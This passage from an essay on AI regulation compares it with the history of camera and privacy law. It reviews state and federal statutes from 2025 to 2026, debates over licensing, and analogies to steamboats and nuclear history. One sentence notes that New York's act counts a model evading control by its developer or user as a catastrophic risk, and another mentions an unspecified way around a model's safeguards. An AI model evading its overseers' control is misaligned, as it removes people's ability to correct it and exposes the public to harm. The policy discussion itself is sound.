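| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Federal executive order on advanced models | June 2026 | Voluntary |
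| Federal export restriction on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | At once, lifted by 1 July |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 |

Lawmakers today also face obstacles that New York's did not in 1903. When the Sperry and Hutchinson Company challenged the 1903 act, it argued that the act violated its liberty and property rights, and Justice Holmes rejected that argument in two paragraphs. A century of free-speech rulings now gives companies a stronger argument. A federal appeals court has already put Minnesota's ban on nudification tools on hold while xAI challenges it. If judges treat a model or its output as speech, a law requiring a license before a model's release would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and court review.

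The states and the federal government also disagree about who should make the rules. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act barely a week after President Trump issued an order meant to take control of AI regulation away from the states. By contrast, Congress had little interest in New York's 1903 privacy law, which followed a dispute over the use of a woman's portrait on flour posters.

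In June 2026 the federal government acted without a new statute. An executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for developers to share their most advanced models with the government. Just Security explains that the order creates no licensing system, and that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. Days later the administration barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon's warning about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the ban. It objects that the government used export-control law for a purpose the law was not designed for.

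This was also doctrinal repurposing, though by officials instead of judges, and it weakens part of Dickinson's case. He warns that officials will enforce technology-specific rules selectively, and he prefers laws that apply to everyone. Export controls long predate these models, yet Transformer found it hard to tell whether the administration was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. An old law with broad wording gave officials at least as much room for favoritism as a new one with published thresholds would have. By August the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only.

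Any national rule also has a limited reach. Franklin Mills was a local company that Roberson could sue in New York. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the federal framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and which include advanced Chinese systems such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. State agencies are also small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that New York's office for AI oversight gained its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect.

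Even where lawmakers can respond to abuses, responding to them one at a time may be a poor method. Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, compare it to whack-a-mole. Their example is the first deepfake laws, which Virginia, California and China adopted in 2019. Public alarm centered on fake pornography and fake videos of politicians, so the laws did too, and Liu and colleagues feared that legislators would neglect less visible uses such as mass-produced false text. In their view, piecemeal lawmaking directs attention to whatever is vivid, which may not be what matters most. Hiring software, for example, can cause harm that no one can photograph. But broad laws can also miss important problems. The first draft of the AI Act, an attempt at one comprehensive scheme, missed the general-purpose models that became the center of the industry eighteen months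 later.

### Duties before any harm

Most of the law that grew up around photography is ex post, meaning that it makes people answer for a harm after it has happened. The new AI statutes are mostly ex ante, meaning that they impose duties beforehand, such as testing a medicine before selling it. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers of advanced models, of which only the last depends on something having gone wrong: to publish a safety framework, to post a report before releasing a new model, to send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents.

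New York requires a similar framework and report, and bars large developers from operating an advanced model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. The EU's high-risk rules will make the provider of a hiring system check its training data for bias and keep records before selling it, and will require employers to tell applicants that they are using it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that employment is among the postponed uses. These rules are the best available response to the hidden-victim problem, because they do not depend on an applicant's guess about a late-night email. Since 2023 New York City has similarly required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

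The American statutes impose duties before harm occurs, but the duties are modest. A developer writes its own safety framework, and it breaks the law mainly if it fails to publish the framework, follow it or tell the truth about it. The acts do not forbid releasing a dangerous model as such. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the smallest revenue that makes a company a large developer. Injured people cannot sue under New York's act or Illinois's, so the state's attorney general has to bring the case.

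They might also miss the chemical accident. New York's act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, committed what would be a serious crime if a human had done it, or evaded control by its developer or user. A system that shut the wrong valve by mistake while following instructions would have done none of these things. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which the act leaves in place.

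Camera makers faced no real counterpart to these duties. No legislature made George Eastman study how people might misuse a Kodak before he sold it, or report it when they did. New York's 1903 act required advertisers to get written consent before using a person's face, but it applied to the user rather than the maker, and nobody checked compliance until a victim complained. Notices banning Kodaks from a beach applied before anyone took a picture, but only on that beach. The closest parallels in the law of images are Illinois's consent rule for faceprints and the bans on nudification tools, which came more than a century later and apply to software.

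The dispute over criminal records is a better precedent for acting early. Citron quotes Senator Sam Ervin telling colleagues in 1974 that "Congress must act before those new systems are developed", because it would be too late to correct mistakes once the systems were running. Congress passed the Privacy Act that year, but let law enforcement agencies exempt their databases from parts of it. In 2003 the FBI exempted the National Crime Information Center from the act's requirement that records be accurate. Ervin was right that such systems are hard to change, but the outcome also shows that exceptions can greatly weaken an early rule.

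### The trouble with one famous case

The camera is one of many possible analogies for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, including electricity, an animal, an alien and a nuclear weapon, and argues that each favors its own kind of regulation. It cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime in a city. Most people preferred policing whether the text called crime a "beast" or a "virus", but those who read "beast" recommended more of it, and those who read "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. Comparing AI to a camera similarly suggests that AI is a neutral tool that some people misuse, which makes it seem natural to punish the misuse and leave the manufacturer alone.

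Scholars who use nuclear history have thought harder about this problem. According to Hatz, their main worries are that a single case cannot show what would have followed from a different decision and that the surviving records are biased. Both worries apply to the camera. Nobody knows what American life would have been like if Congress had passed the "Bill to Protect Ladies" in 1888, and the records cover only the people who sued.

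A subtler bias affects which cases people remember. The Kodak is famous among lawyers because Warren and Brandeis wrote a famous article, and it appeals to opponents of regulation because most people now think the fears were exaggerated. A technology that turned out badly would support a different argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom had convened, examines the tobacco and oil industries, where companies misrepresented what they knew about the harm their products did. It concludes from these cases that developers should have to disclose more, as SB 53 requires, but states that it is not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

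Hatz allows that analogies can be useful. They can supply concepts, widen the range of policies that people consider, and warn against what failed before. For warnings, the differences between two technologies are often the most informative part. The camera is useful as a warning because judges who saw no harm in a snapshot taken in public left nothing in place to stop Clearview AI from collecting billions of them.

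A fairer test would choose the technologies before looking at how the law treated them. Steamboats were as American as the Kodak and nearly as famous. Their boilers kept exploding, and in 1852, after an earlier act had done little good, Congress required federal inspections and licenses for engineers and pilots. Elevators, cars and aircraft all eventually came under inspection or licensing rules as well, while phonographs, typewriters and cameras did not. This list is also short and somewhat hand-picked, but it shows a clear pattern in which lawmakers inspected the machines that could kill people when they failed. That pattern suggests the camera is a reasonable guide to regulating AI voice cloning but a poor one to regulating AI used in a chemical plant.
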